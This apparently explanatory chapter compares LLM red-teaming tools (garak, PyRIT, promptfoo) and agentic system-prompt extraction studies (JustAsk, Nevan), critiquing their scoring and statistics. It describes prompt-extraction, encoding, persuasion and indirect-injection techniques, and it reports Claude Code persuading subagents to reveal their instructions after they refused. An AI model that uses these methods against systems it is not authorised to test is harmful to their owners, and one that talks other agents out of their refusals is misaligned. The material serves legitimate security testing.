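Jawad and Brunel could rerun Raccoon's templates on newer models because the texts were public, but they had to supply the system prompts and much of the scoring themselves. garak combines these parts in one free program, which the chip company NVIDIA maintains with outside contributors. It works much like a network security scanner, sending many known test inputs and recording which ones cause a failure. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, which test for problems ranging from prompt injection to recommendations of software packages that don't exist.

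### One run from start to finish

Suppose the developer of the recipe assistant wants to know whether a note in a recipe can make the assistant add a sentence about football. The developer first chooses a generator, garak's name for the connection to the target. According to NVIDIA, the target can be a bare model or a complete application with filters and tools, so the developer can scan the same version of the assistant that people will use.

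The probe comes next and supplies test prompts aimed at one kind of failure. For this test, the developer would probably have to write one, using the recipe note as its template. An optional step called a buff changes each prompt before garak sends it, for instance by paraphrasing or translating it, and can turn one prompt into several. The generator then sends every prompt five times by default.

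A detector scores each reply from 0 to 1. Here it would only need to look for the word "football". Each probe lists its own detectors, and in the default mode described in garak's documentation, a component called the harness runs only those. An evaluator then turns the scores into rates.

garak's *Reporting* lists three output files: a full record of the run, a shorter log of the successful attacks, and a summary to read in a browser. The full record holds every prompt, reply and score, so a second tester can see what the model received and rescore the old replies if a better detector appears.

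A result only counts as a failure if the developer didn't want the behaviour. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *garak*, the paper that introduced the tool, that a model without a policy has no failures to find. A newer feature applies this idea by checking how the target responds to a plain request, which shows whether the attack made any difference. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* described the feature as experimental and incomplete in July 2026. The feature also stores an attack's technique separately from the behaviour it is meant to produce, much as an attack library separates template from payload.

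### Static, dynamic and adaptive probes

NVIDIA uses the terms "static", "dynamic" and "adaptive" without defining them. As in static and adaptive testing, static probes send a fixed list of prompts and adaptive probes react to the replies. A dynamic probe presumably assembles its prompts when the run starts, for example by combining templates with a fresh sample of data, and doesn't change them during the run.

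Most of the original probes followed a set plan, which Derczynski and colleagues considered brittle. Their first adaptive probe used a small model, GPT-2, trained on conversations in which a chatbot eventually produced toxic text. In a small test, the probe drew toxic replies from all seven target models, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. The probe did not test extraction or override, but it showed that a scanner could generate attacks as well as store them.

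Version 0.15.0 introduced two later, more ambitious additions along with the system prompt extraction probe, according to Cankurt's *Garak*, an independent guide updated in May 2026. One is based on GOAT, a system that holds plain-language conversations with a target and draws on several known techniques, according to *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*. garak classifies this probe as a jailbreak, so it does little to fill the gap in extraction testing.

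The other is Agent Breaker, which tests agents that use tools. A second model analyzes each tool, writes an attack and revises it after a failure, making up to five attempts per tool by default. garak's documentation calls the probe multi-turn, but each attempt opens a new conversation, so the probe doesn't build pressure gradually within one conversation. It also checks for success by talking to the agent, which can be wrong about what it has done, so a log of the tool calls would be better evidence.

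Agent Breaker is off by default, so a developer who runs a standard scan of an email assistant and sees no agent failures may not have tested for them.

### How contributors add to the library and label it

Anyone can propose a new test by submitting example prompts, according to garak's *FAQ*. Derczynski and colleagues designed the tool so that adding an attack takes one short piece of Python. NVIDIA and the community maintain garak jointly, according to NVIDIA's *garak* site. In the release notes for version 0.12.0, NVIDIA (2025) credited each change to a named contributor. One of those changes removed a generator, so new versions can drop components as well as add them.

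The reported size of garak's library depends on what is counted. Cankurt reports more than 50 probe modules, while NVIDIA reports more than 190 individual probes, several of which can share a module. A single probe can send thousands of prompts, so neither figure is the number of attack texts.

Tags link each probe to outside lists, including OWASP's risks for language model applications, the AI Vulnerability Database and the EU AI Act. A tester can run every probe with a given tag or group the report by one of the lists. But the tags need checking. The extraction probe carries OWASP's number for prompt injection, so its results appear under that heading. garak's page on the Agent Breaker probe links to "excessive agency", number 6 on OWASP's 2025 list, but the probe is tagged 1, 7 and 8, apparently following an earlier edition's numbering. A team that selected number 6 would miss the probe.

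garak sorts its probes into tiers by priority, favouring those that reveal a security risk, concern a common set-up or test resistance to deliberate attack.

| Tier | When to worry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A low pass rate, or a score below that of other models | System prompt extraction |
| 2 | A score below that of other models | Writing malicious code |
| 3 | Depends on the application | Encoded prompts; Agent Breaker |
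| 9 | Usually safe to ignore | Duplicates and retired probes |

A "low" pass rate here is one below 40%, so a model that leaks its system prompt in half of all attempts is not counted as having a problem in absolute terms. The same page also gives a stricter reading of tier 1, in which any pass rate below 100% suggests a possible vulnerability. The stricter reading is more useful to a developer with something to protect, because an attacker can keep trying.

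### Planting a system prompt

The extraction probe takes system prompts from two public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and uses a sample of 50 by default. It sets one as the system prompt of a test conversation, so the exact text it is trying to extract is known. It then sends an attack built from a separate file of templates, which include direct requests, encoding tricks and role-play.

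Because the two parts are separate, users can add a template without changing the system prompts, or point the probe at a different dataset. But the number of tests grows quickly. With 20 templates, 50 system prompts and five replies to each combination, a full run would need 5,000 replies. Garak's general cap on prompts applies to this probe, so a run may not try every combination.

The default test measures how well the model protects 50 prompts written by other people, so its results reflect the model more than any particular application. A developer whose prompt contains stronger instructions about privacy, or whose application filters replies, could get quite different results. To test the recipe assistant itself, the developer would need to supply its real system prompt as the text to compare against.

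### Scoring a leak by its characters

The probe's detector compares character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. With garak's default of n = 4, the word "recipe" contains three: "reci", "ecip" and "cipe". Spaces and punctuation count, but capital letters make no difference. The score is

score = (the system prompt's 4-grams that appear in the reply) / (all 4-grams in the system prompt).

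For example, the system prompt "Suggest vegetarian recipes first." has 33 characters, so it exceeds the detector's minimum of 20 and contains 30 4-grams, all different.

| Reply | 4-grams found | Score | Reveals the instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suggest vegetarian recipes first." | 30 | 1.00 | Yes |
| "I suggest recipes without meat first." | 15 | 0.50 | Yes |
| "Offer meat-free dishes before any others." | 0 | 0.00 | Yes |
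| "Propose d'abord des recettes végétariennes." | 2 | 0.07 | Yes, in French |
| "Here are some vegetarian recipes." | 16 | 0.53 | No |

The ordinary answer in the last row scores higher than both paraphrases and the translation. A very short system prompt exaggerates this problem, but a longer one can still share phrases with a reply that leaks nothing. A translation's score also depends on how closely its spelling resembles the English. A German version, "Schlage zuerst vegetarische Rezepte vor.", scores 0.27 because "vegetarische" looks more like the English word, although it reveals no more than the French.

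The detector would also miss a copy in Base64 or one with a space between every letter, which scores zero. This matters because some of the probe's own templates use encoding. ROUGE-L, the word-order measure in Raccoon, would miss the same copies, although the n-gram score works better than ROUGE-L when a reply rearranges whole sentences.

The cut-off determines which of these replies count as leaks, but garak's description of the detector doesn't give one. At 0.5, the detector would flag the close paraphrase and the innocent answer but miss the free paraphrase and both translations. At 0.6, it would flag only the exact copy. garak also has a stricter version for near-exact copies, which should reduce false alarms but can't catch the missed leaks.

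If the whole reply is a word-for-word excerpt from the system prompt, the detector gives it 0.95. For example, a reply that hits the length limit after "Suggest vegetarian" contains 15 of the 30 4-grams and would normally score 0.50, but this rule raises it to 0.95. That is sensible for a copy that breaks off, but the rule is narrow. If the model writes "Sure: Suggest vegetarian", the full reply no longer appears in the prompt, and the score returns to 0.50. The documented settings also include no minimum excerpt length, so the single word "vegetarian" would apparently score 0.95 too.

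A tester who cares about the substance of a prompt should therefore read a sample of the passes as well as the hits, or add a second detector that matches text by meaning.

### What a failure rate means

After each probe, garak prints a row for each detector. A result of 225/250 means that 225 of 250 replies passed, so the failure rate, or attack success rate, is 10%. This rate applies only to those prompts and that detector, so it doesn't mean that 10% of attackers would succeed or that the application is 90% secure.

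A tester also cannot rank two weaknesses by their failure rates, because scores from different probes have no common scale, according to garak's FAQ. A 5% failure rate on a few difficult attacks could be more worrying than 30% on many trivial ones. The FAQ also says that the results do not have scientific validity.

To show how the failures are spread across prompts, garak also reports hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k replies to the same prompt is a failure, averaged over all prompts. If a prompt received n replies and c of them failed, the standard estimate is

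hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One failure in five replies gives a hit@1 of 20%, a hit@2 of 40% and a hit@5 of 100%. When k equals the number of replies, the measure is the same as the per-instance rate that Damianakis and Psounis use.

### How confidence intervals help

A second scan of the same target would probably not produce exactly 25 failures. garak estimates this uncertainty with a bootstrap. It draws at random from its results, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the same size, then calculates that set's failure rate. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the confidence interval.

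For 25 failures in 250 replies, the interval runs from about 6% to 14%. For three failures in 30 replies, the smallest sample for which garak gives an interval, the rate is also 10%, but the interval runs from zero to a little over 20%. If a developer rewrites the system prompt and the rate falls from 10% to 7% in a scan of 250 replies, chance could easily explain the change.

These intervals can be too narrow. Five replies to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so 250 replies to 50 prompts carry less information than replies to 250 different prompts. In the extreme case, where five prompts fail every time and 45 never do, the test has effectively 50 results and the interval should be about 2% to 18%. If a row has no failures, a simple bootstrap gives an interval of 0% to 0%, because resampling 250 passes can only produce passes. Yet a target with a true failure rate of 1.2% would pass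 all 250 tests about one time in twenty.

Detector errors are a separate source of uncertainty. Suppose 20% of replies really leak the prompt, and the detector catches 70% of leaks but also flags 2% of harmless replies. The scan will report a leak rate of 15.6%, and a larger sample won't correct the error. garak adjusts its intervals when it has measured a detector's error rates, and otherwise treats the detector as perfect. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* shows an evaluation of 38 detectors dated January 2026, before the release that added the extraction probe, so it probably didn't include that probe's detector.

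### Comparing scans from different versions

A new version of garak can change the result even if the target stays the same, because its attacks, detectors or default settings may differ. For example, an earlier NVIDIA guide gave the default as ten replies per prompt, compared with five now. With fewer replies, the target has fewer chances to fail on each prompt, so the number of vulnerable prompts could drop between an old scan and a new one solely because of the setting.

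A target's relative score can also change when garak's maintainers update the models it is compared with. garak compares each pass rate with those of a group of recent models and reports a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below their average. If a target passes 80% of tests and the group averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the target's Z-score is +1. If the maintainers replace the group with stronger models that average 85%, with the same standard deviation, the score falls to −0.5. garak's *Calibration* acknowledges that frequent updates to the group make runs hard to compare, but old models would be a poor standard for new ones.

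garak can also combine a whole scan into a single number from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and here a new probe can have a large effect. As garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains, the program grades each probe and detector pair from 1 to 5, takes the harmonic mean within each of the first two tiers, and gives tier 1 twice the weight of tier 2. The harmonic mean pulls the result towards the worst grades. Suppose a target has two tier 1 grades of 5 and a tier 2 mean of 4. Its overall score is (2 × 5 + 4) / 3, or 4.7. If the next version adds an extraction probe and the target gets a 1 on it, the tier 1 mean drops to 2.1 and the overall score to 2.8. The target is no weaker than before, but the scan now includes something it fails.

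Agent Breaker is in tier 3, which doesn't count towards this score. The documentation warns against using the score in place of the full report, and says to compare it only between runs with the same version and configuration. A checksum printed with the score helps catch mismatches.

Using one version of garak indefinitely would keep scans comparable but make them less informative. Derczynski and colleagues point out that fixed sets of prompts lose value as developers learn to handle them, so a rising pass rate may show only that a model has improved on old, public attacks. A team upgrading garak can scan the current application with both versions. Comparing the old version's results with the last scan shows whether the application has changed, and the new version's results give a baseline for later scans.

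## PyRIT and promptfoo, tools that combine attack components

garak's probes mostly come as finished tests, with prompts already matched to detectors. PyRIT and promptfoo break an attack into smaller parts, such as a goal, a starting text and a transformation, and the tester decides how to join them. In both tools, chaining techniques means connecting software components. A tester can produce thousands of attacks this way in minutes, but running and scoring them takes much longer, and many of them may repeat the same idea.

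### Who maintains the tools

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, created PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) and maintains it with outside contributors. Version 1.2.1 includes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a programming framework, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT*. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) says PyRIT enabled the team to move from fully manual probing to testing supported by automation. Microsoft (2025) also built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for AI models and agents.

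Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, following an acquisition announced in March, and its code remains open source under the MIT licence. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting models from many providers.

### How PyRIT puts an attack together

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a planted note can make the recipe assistant mention football. The first component is a dataset, which holds starting prompts, templates and objectives. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, PyRIT 0.10.0 began storing objectives separately from prompts because many prompts can serve one objective. This also helps with scoring, since PyRIT can judge the reply against the objective rather than against a prompt that may disguise its purpose.

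Converters then change the prompt, for example by translating it or putting it in a Word document, and a tester can stack several in a chosen order. Some converters call a language model, for instance to rephrase a prompt, so the same input may produce different text on another run.

The target is whatever receives the prompt, often a language model. Microsoft also gives the example of a storage account, where PyRIT places a file for a second target to read. For the recipe assistant, the first target could be a test web page and the second the assistant that fetches it. PyRIT can therefore represent how an indirect injection reaches the assistant as well as how it is worded.

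A scorer evaluates the reply and returns a true/false value or a number on a scale. Memory stores the conversations, scores and results in a database and provides information that later steps need, such as earlier messages in a conversation or the address of a planted file.

In PyRIT, the component that runs all the others is now called an attack. Older documentation and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* call it an orchestrator. In the code, attacks belong to a broader group called executors. Rubin Lake's *PyRIT*, a consultancy's assessment, reports that version 1.0, released in July 2026, removed earlier interfaces and changed the format of the memory database. Old scripts may therefore need changes beyond renaming.

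A single-turn attack sends one new message, sometimes after inserting a prepared conversation, while a multi-turn attack sends several. In many multi-turn attacks, a second model writes each message in response to the target's last reply, and a scorer's result determines whether the attack stops. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* also includes attacks that send a fixed sequence with no second model, so a multi-turn test doesn't necessarily adapt to the target's replies.

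PyRIT's parts are interchangeable, so a tester can use a converter that does nothing as a control. If the planted note works 10% of the time with the control and 25% with a real converter, the real converter probably caused the increase, provided everything else is the same and the sample is large enough.

### Plugins and strategies in promptfoo

promptfoo makes its main division between the failure under test and the way a test reaches the application. In Promptfoo's *Architecture*, a plugin generates inputs aimed at one kind of failure, and a strategy delivers them. The strategy might encode the input or turn it into a longer conversation. A strategy called "basic" controls whether the unmodified inputs stay in the test set.

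The prompt extraction plugin requires the tester to supply the application's real system prompt as ground truth. According to Promptfoo's *Prompt Extraction Plugin*, it then generates requests that ask for the instructions directly, ask for only part of them, use social engineering, or invent a situation that seems to justify disclosure. A strategy can change the form of any of these requests without changing its goal.

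The division between plugins and strategies is less clear than the names suggest. An unmodified request from this plugin may already contain a false claim of authority, in which case comparing it with an encoded version measures what encoding adds to social engineering. Strategies also include both encoding, which changes how a text is constructed, and longer conversations, which change how it is delivered. PIAtlas keeps construction and delivery separate. A team that wants to know which techniques it has covered would need to label the finished texts.

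The plugin's pass criteria are also strict. The reply should reveal no part of the system prompt and no details of the assistant's instructions or capabilities. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets an assistant describe its capabilities. A reply from the recipe assistant such as "I can suggest recipes, but I can't share my instructions" follows the *Model Spec* but could fail a literal reading of promptfoo's criteria. A developer should decide which standard applies before counting failures.

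The two tools' components correspond roughly as follows.

| Role | PyRIT | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|
| Define the goal | Objective | Plugin |
| Supply the starting text | Dataset | Plugin |
| Transform the text | Converter | Strategy |
| Run a conversation | Attack | Strategy |
| Receive the test | Target | Target |
| Judge the reply | Scorer | Grader |

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that an operator has to configure and run tools such as PyRIT. The number and variety of tests therefore depend heavily on the operator's choices. The paper presents an agent that assembles attacks from a plain-language request.

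### How the number of tests grows

Suppose a tester has G goals, T templates and C transformations, and applies up to three different transformations in sequence. If order matters, the number of tests is

N = G × T × [1 + C + C(C − 1) + C(C − 1)(C − 2)].

The 1 stands for the untransformed text. With five goals, 20 templates and six transformations, the total grows quickly.

| Transformations allowed | Versions of each text | Tests |
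|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 |
| Up to one | 7 | 700 |
| Up to two | 37 | 3,700 |
| Up to three | 157 | 15,700 |

Collecting five replies to each of the 15,700 tests would take 78,500 requests, or almost two days at 30 requests a minute.

All of these tests still use the same 20 templates. A seventh transformation would add 10,300 tests, but if every template relies on a false claim of authority, none of them would test role-play. Adding one role-play template would create only 785 tests, but they would cover a technique missing from the other 15,700.

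Some combinations also produce duplicates. Converting an English text to capitals and then to lower case usually gives the same result as converting it to lower case alone. Other combinations produce text that the target can't read, which can make an application look safer than it is. If ten of the 100 plain tests succeed, the attack success rate is 10%. If the tester adds the 600 tests with one transformation and none of them succeeds, the rate falls to 1.4%. Reporting results separately for each template and transformation avoids this problem.

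### A library of 279 prompts

Jannawar (2026) built a much smaller library for *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington. It combined prompts that Jannawar had used to win capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a test system to find a hidden text, with successful entries supplied by the organisers of an industry competition and techniques from published research. The contest prompts had already worked against a defended system, and the published techniques provided a baseline of known attacks.

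Jannawar removed duplicates, generalized prompts written for one product, and matched each prompt to OWASP's list of risks. Of the 279 prompts, 85 test for injection and jailbreaking, and 75 of those also test for prompt extraction. Another 82 are for testing systems that retrieve documents, 52 test for disclosure of sensitive data, and the other 60 test for harmful, off-topic or false answers.

Each library entry has only an identifier, a technique name and the prompt text. This makes new prompts easy to add, but it loses some of the benefit of choosing the sources carefully, because users can't tell which prompts won a contest, which came from a paper, or what kind of defence they overcame.

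Jannawar tested three versions of a purpose-built chatbot. The first had a basic system prompt, the second had stronger instructions against injection, and the third added document retrieval to the second. The reported success rates, which include partial successes, were 39.8%, 13.6% and 20.1%.

These rates need care because all three use 279 as the denominator, although many prompts did not apply to every version. Dividing by the number of labelled replies instead gives about 56%, 19% and 57%. The third figure is especially uncertain because the thesis reports labels for only 99 of the 249 prompts that applied to that version. Jannawar also calls the overall rates "expected" and words much of the results chapter as predictions. The same prompts applied to the first two versions, so the large drop between them is at least consistent with the stronger system prompt helping.

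### Static and evolutionary testing

Jannawar also tested an evolutionary method, which starts with ten jailbreak prompts and uses GPT-4o to rewrite the most promising ones. After each round, a program scores the replies from 0 to 1, where 0.85 or higher counts as a breakthrough, and the best prompts move on to the next round. In a single run against each version of the chatbot, the method reached a breakthrough in three to five rounds.

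Jannawar concludes that evolved prompts can break systems that resist the whole static library. The reported experiment does not support this, because the static library had 34 clear successes against the version with stronger instructions. If one success counts as breaking a system, both methods broke all three versions.

A breakthrough also doesn't confirm a leak. The absence of refusal phrases makes up 30% of the score, and patterns that suggest disclosure, including references to a system prompt or instructions, make up 25%. A reply with full marks on everything else could reach 0.85 with only 40% of the marks for disclosure. An invented system prompt might therefore score as well as the real one.

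A better comparison would give both methods the same number of requests, repeat the evolutionary run many times, check every supposed leak against the real system prompt, and count the different weaknesses each method found. The evolutionary method may well do better, since it can use information from earlier replies, but three runs with an uncertain measure of success can't show by how much.

### When a model judges the result

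Automated testing often uses three models. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a target, an adversarial model that writes the prompts, and a grader that marks each reply as a pass or fail. The grader can recognise paraphrases but can also misclassify a reply.

Microsoft (2026) found that disclaimers and polite wording could cause PyRIT's scorers to miss harmful content, and that the scorers also flagged some harmless content as harmful. To measure these errors, the PyRIT team collected hundreds of prompts and replies and had people grade them.

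Reviewing false alarms becomes a serious burden as the number of tests grows. Suppose 1% of replies to the 15,700 combined tests contain a real leak. A grader that catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies would flag about 141 real leaks and 311 harmless replies. Someone would have to read all 452, and about seven in ten would be false alarms.

Adaptive testing can also cause errors because the grader's result determines when a test stops. promptfoo keeps trying until it detects a vulnerability or reaches a limit on attempts. If each of ten attempts has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a test of an application that never leaks would report a failure about 18% of the time. A false alarm also ends the test before a later attempt can find a real leak.

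Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* describes how PyRIT can combine scorers, for example by requiring that a reply is not a refusal and that a judge finds the forbidden content. If two scorers make independent errors, and each catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 0.25% but catches only 81% of leaks. Two judges that use the same model may share many of their mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of a leak.

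Jannawar used GPT-4o to label replies as a success, a possible success or a failure, and its labels matched human judgement for 86 of 91 replies (94.5%). Jannawar writes that GPT-4o never confused success with failure, but the accompanying table in the thesis includes two "success" labels that human review changed to "no success". Even if GPT-4o judged one chatbot's replies accurately, it might be less accurate on another's, where leaks may take different forms.

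Consistency is separate from accuracy, and Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* measures it with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 or more is strong. PyRIT calculates alpha separately for the human graders, for repeated scoring by the same model, and for humans and model together. A judge that makes the same mistake every time would get a perfect score for repeated runs but a lower one for agreement with people. Making the judge's output less random, as Jannawar did, can improve its consistency but not its accuracy.

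A planted secret avoids some of these problems. Jannawar put ten random strings in restricted documents, and four appeared in the chatbot's replies. A text search can confirm such a leak because the model is extremely unlikely to invent the string. The search can't detect a paraphrase of the document, so a planted secret works best alongside a judge.

### Cost and repeatability

Adaptive tests can cost much more than static ones. Running 100 single-message tests and grading every reply with a model takes 200 model calls. Running 100 conversations of up to ten turns, with an adversarial model and a grader working on every turn, can take up to 3,000. The target also has to process more text on each turn as a conversation grows. Stopping at the first success saves money, but the tester learns little about how often later attempts would have worked.

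Repeating a run exactly is difficult. promptfoo requests its initial attacks from a cloud service, so they may change even if the tester's local software stays the same. Later attacks depend on the target's replies. A tester can also replace the grading model, as Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications* explains, and a new grader may label the same replies differently. A useful record therefore includes the generated texts, all replies, the software version and the models used in each role.

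Testers should record failed requests separately from unsuccessful attacks. Jannawar found that too many simultaneous requests can make a target return errors, which the evolutionary program scores like unsuccessful attacks. An overloaded application would then appear to resist attacks it never processed.

After fixing a weakness, a developer can rerun the saved attacks that exposed it. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the guide to another testing tool, recommends keeping successful attacks for this purpose and treating a clean run as evidence of safety, not proof. The developer can then use a fresh adaptive run to search for new wordings that exploit the same weakness.

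### Authorisation and isolated test systems

promptfoo can send attacks to any address that the tester's machine can reach, according to Promptfoo's *Getting started*. Access to an application is not permission to attack it, and a large run could slow the service or trigger real actions. For its managed testing service, OpenAI's *Red teaming* allows only assets that the customer owns or has express permission to test. The same rule makes sense for a tool running on the tester's own machine. Jannawar also recommends written permission from the system's owner and an agreed limit on the request rate.

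The test system should use the same model, system prompt, filters and tools as the real application, but separate data and accounts. Separate data is especially important when testing indirect injection, because if a tester plants a note in a shared document store, a real user's assistant might retrieve it and follow its instructions. An email assistant under test should send messages only to test addresses.

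The test records also need protection, because an intruder could learn from a log which attacks worked, and a prompt extraction log may contain the confidential system prompt. Promptfoo states that ordinary evaluations run locally, but its red-team workflow uses a cloud service, so a developer should check what information leaves the machine before supplying a confidential prompt. After testing, the developer has to remove planted notes and secrets from the document store, or they may appear in answers to real users.

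## JustAsk and Nevan, agents that choose among known techniques

PyRIT and promptfoo can use a model to write each message of an attack, but the tester still chooses the techniques. In two studies from 2026, an AI agent also does much of the choosing. JustAsk, released in January, reports recovering the system prompts of all 41 models it targeted. Nevan, released in November, got a planted secret out of 296 of 363 models. These results are hard to compare because Nevan's researchers knew exactly what each model was hiding, while JustAsk's mostly did not.

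### A fixed library and a rule for choosing from it

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) began with an experiment on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which hands parts of a job to smaller agents. Claude Code disclosed its instructions when the researchers asked for them. The smaller agents refused at first, but Claude Code then persuaded them to disclose theirs. This suggested that a coding agent could extract instructions from other companies' models too.

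JustAsk's library has 14 single-turn and 14 multi-turn entries. Six of the single-turn entries change the form or framing of a request, for instance its language or layout, and the other eight use human persuasion tactics, such as flattery or claims of authority. Half of the multi-turn entries gradually shift the subject of a conversation, and the other half rely on commitment and reciprocity. The agent writes the wording itself and can combine several entries in one message, much like Raccoon's compound attacks. People chose the 28 entries, so Zheng and colleagues' statement that JustAsk needs no handcrafted prompts is true only of the wording.

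A ten-turn conversation could draw on trillions of sequences of entries, so the agent needs some way to decide what to try. It gives each entry the score

r + c√(ln N / n),

where r is the entry's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c is √2. The first term favours entries that have worked, and the second favours entries with few trials.

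Suppose the agent has made 20 attempts. One entry has worked in five of its ten attempts and scores 1.27. Another has failed both times but scores 1.73, so the agent tries it again. If it fails twice more, its score drops to 1.24, while the first entry's score rises to 1.29 and puts it ahead.

However, the rule may have had little chance to learn. In the published pseudocode, each model starts with a blank record and a budget of 20 attempts, and the run ends at the first success, so no entry can build up a good record on that model. There are 28 entries, so an agent following the usual convention of trying untested ones first would never repeat an entry within its 20 attempts. The rule can learn only if records carry over from one model to the next, which the researchers seem to intend. But they also report that 85% of models gave a successful result on the first attempt, so most runs ended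 before the agent had any failures to react to. Comparing the rule with random choice would show how much it adds.

### What JustAsk counts as a success

An outsider normally cannot check an extracted commercial system prompt against the original, so JustAsk measures consistency. It compares answers obtained with the same technique, then answers obtained with different techniques, and averages the two scores. An average of at least 0.7 counts as a successful extraction.

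To compare two answers, an embedding model turns each one into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. If a and b are the two lists, the similarity is

sim = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Unlike with word-overlap measures, two texts with the same meaning should score close to 1 even if they share few words.

Zhang and colleagues had already used agreement as evidence in their 2023 study of prompt extraction. They reasoned that a model is less likely to have invented a prompt if several attacks produce the same one. They trained a classifier on 16,000 extractions from known prompts to predict how much of the real text each one contained. When the classifier was confident, it was right more than 90% of the time for most of the models they tested. But they looked for agreement on wording, which is unlikely to happen by chance, and every target in their test had a real prompt.

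JustAsk's 100% success rate depends heavily on the cut-off, which Zheng and colleagues chose after looking at the distribution of scores.

| Minimum consistency | Models that pass | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 41 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 37 | 90.2% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 19 | 46.3% |

Averaging also helps six of the 41 models pass. Each scored below 0.7 for consistency either between repeated answers or between answers to different techniques, but the other score raised the average enough. There is also some doubt about the data, because the caption of the full results table says that the researchers recorded the first kind of consistency for two models and the second for 32, but the table gives both for all 41.

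Zheng and colleagues report that 86% of successful extractions needed only single-turn techniques, which suggests that long conversations are rarely necessary. The full table lists a multi-turn method for eight models, which would make the single-turn share 80%. Either figure supports that conclusion, as long as the answers really came from system prompts.

Most of the extractions were vague. Across 41 models, the researchers class one extraction (2%) as verbatim, 12 (29%) as strong semantic matches with detailed rules, and 28 (68%) as weak matches that give little more than a basic identity and general principles. A developer worried about a confidential prompt would care far more about the 13 verbatim or strong matches than about the 28 weak ones.

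### How answers can agree without a leak

In the paper's worked example, a model says in one answer that a certain company made it, that it tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that it declines harmful requests. In the other, it says much the same in different words. The two answers score 0.891, which the researchers take as a confident success, but almost any commercial assistant could give both answers from its training alone.

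Of the 46 reconstructed prompts (41 from the models and five from Claude Code and its smaller agents), 96% mention avoiding harm, 91% being helpful and 89% being honest. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the industry has converged on these principles. Companies do train models on them, so models would probably mention them even if their system prompts didn't.

Prompts from finished products seem to vary more. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited system prompts from 88 commercial products. Some organisations averaged more than 60 user-protecting instructions per product, while others averaged fewer than five.

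Some of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt to reveal. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one programming interface. A developer who calls a model this way usually supplies the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts*, for example, explains that Claude's web and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and that updates to it do not apply to the programming interface. Other providers may add hidden instructions, especially to search assistants. If a model has no hidden instructions, its answer to a question about them can only describe its training or be made up.

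For example, suppose that out of 40 models, 20 have a hidden prompt and reveal it consistently, and another 15 have no prompt but describe their training consistently. A consistency test would count all 35 as successes, even though 15 of them had no prompt to leak.

There is direct evidence that some answers did not come from a system prompt. Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those never named the right one. A company is unlikely to put a competitor's name in its own system prompt. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contained other companies' model outputs. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that at least part of these supposed extractions came from training. One model named three different developers, depending on the technique, and still passed with a score of 0.77.

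### Checks against real prompts

Zheng and colleagues offer several checks to address the objection that models might be inventing their answers. Two of these checks compare extracted text with a real prompt.

The first uses Grok, whose developer, xAI, publishes its system prompts. JustAsk's version scored 0.89 for similarity to the published one and included details too specific to be general principles, such as its markup tags and the name of a subscription. However, xAI says it does not protect these prompts, so Grok was an easy target. The published copy is also an imperfect standard. In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noted that xAI had blamed an incident on a line in Grok's system prompt that did not appear in the published history.

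The second check uses Claude Code, whose prompts other people had recovered by decompiling it. JustAsk's version of the prompt for one of the smaller agents scored 0.94 and contained the same ban on changing files. This is good evidence that the method can recover the substance of a real prompt. But because Claude Code has a prompt, the check doesn't test what happens when a model has none.

The researchers also checked the structure of the extracted prompts. They say that 91% state an order of priority among instructions, as published research on production prompts would predict. However, their full table shows a priority order for only 12 of the 41 models (29%). Adding all five Claude Code prompts would raise that to 37%.

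The most general argument for relying on consistency is its correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the real prompt, in tests where the researchers knew that prompt. The paper's table for this test has 12 measurements, taken at three points in conversations with four models. Consistency and similarity both rise as each conversation goes on, which would by itself produce a strong correlation. Similarity was only 0.58 to 0.65 when consistency was between 0.70 and 0.75, just above the pass mark, and 0.78 to 0.89 when consistency was 0.83 or more. A higher pass mark would therefore give more reliable extractions, but far fewer than 41 models would meet it.

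All four models in that test had a system prompt. A simple control would be to ask the same questions of models without one. If those models also scored above 0.7, a pass would not be evidence of a leak.

### Secrecy instructions tested on known prompts

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether telling a model to keep its system prompt secret makes a difference. They gave four models three versions of a known prompt and measured how closely the extracted text matched the prompt.

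| Secrecy instruction | Average similarity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | |
| One sentence asking the model not to share its configuration | 0.676 | 6.0% |
| A long instruction describing the attack techniques, with a set refusal | 0.587 | 18.4% |

The long instruction lowered similarity for all four models. The short one had little effect, and similarity rose slightly for one model, from 0.600 to 0.616.

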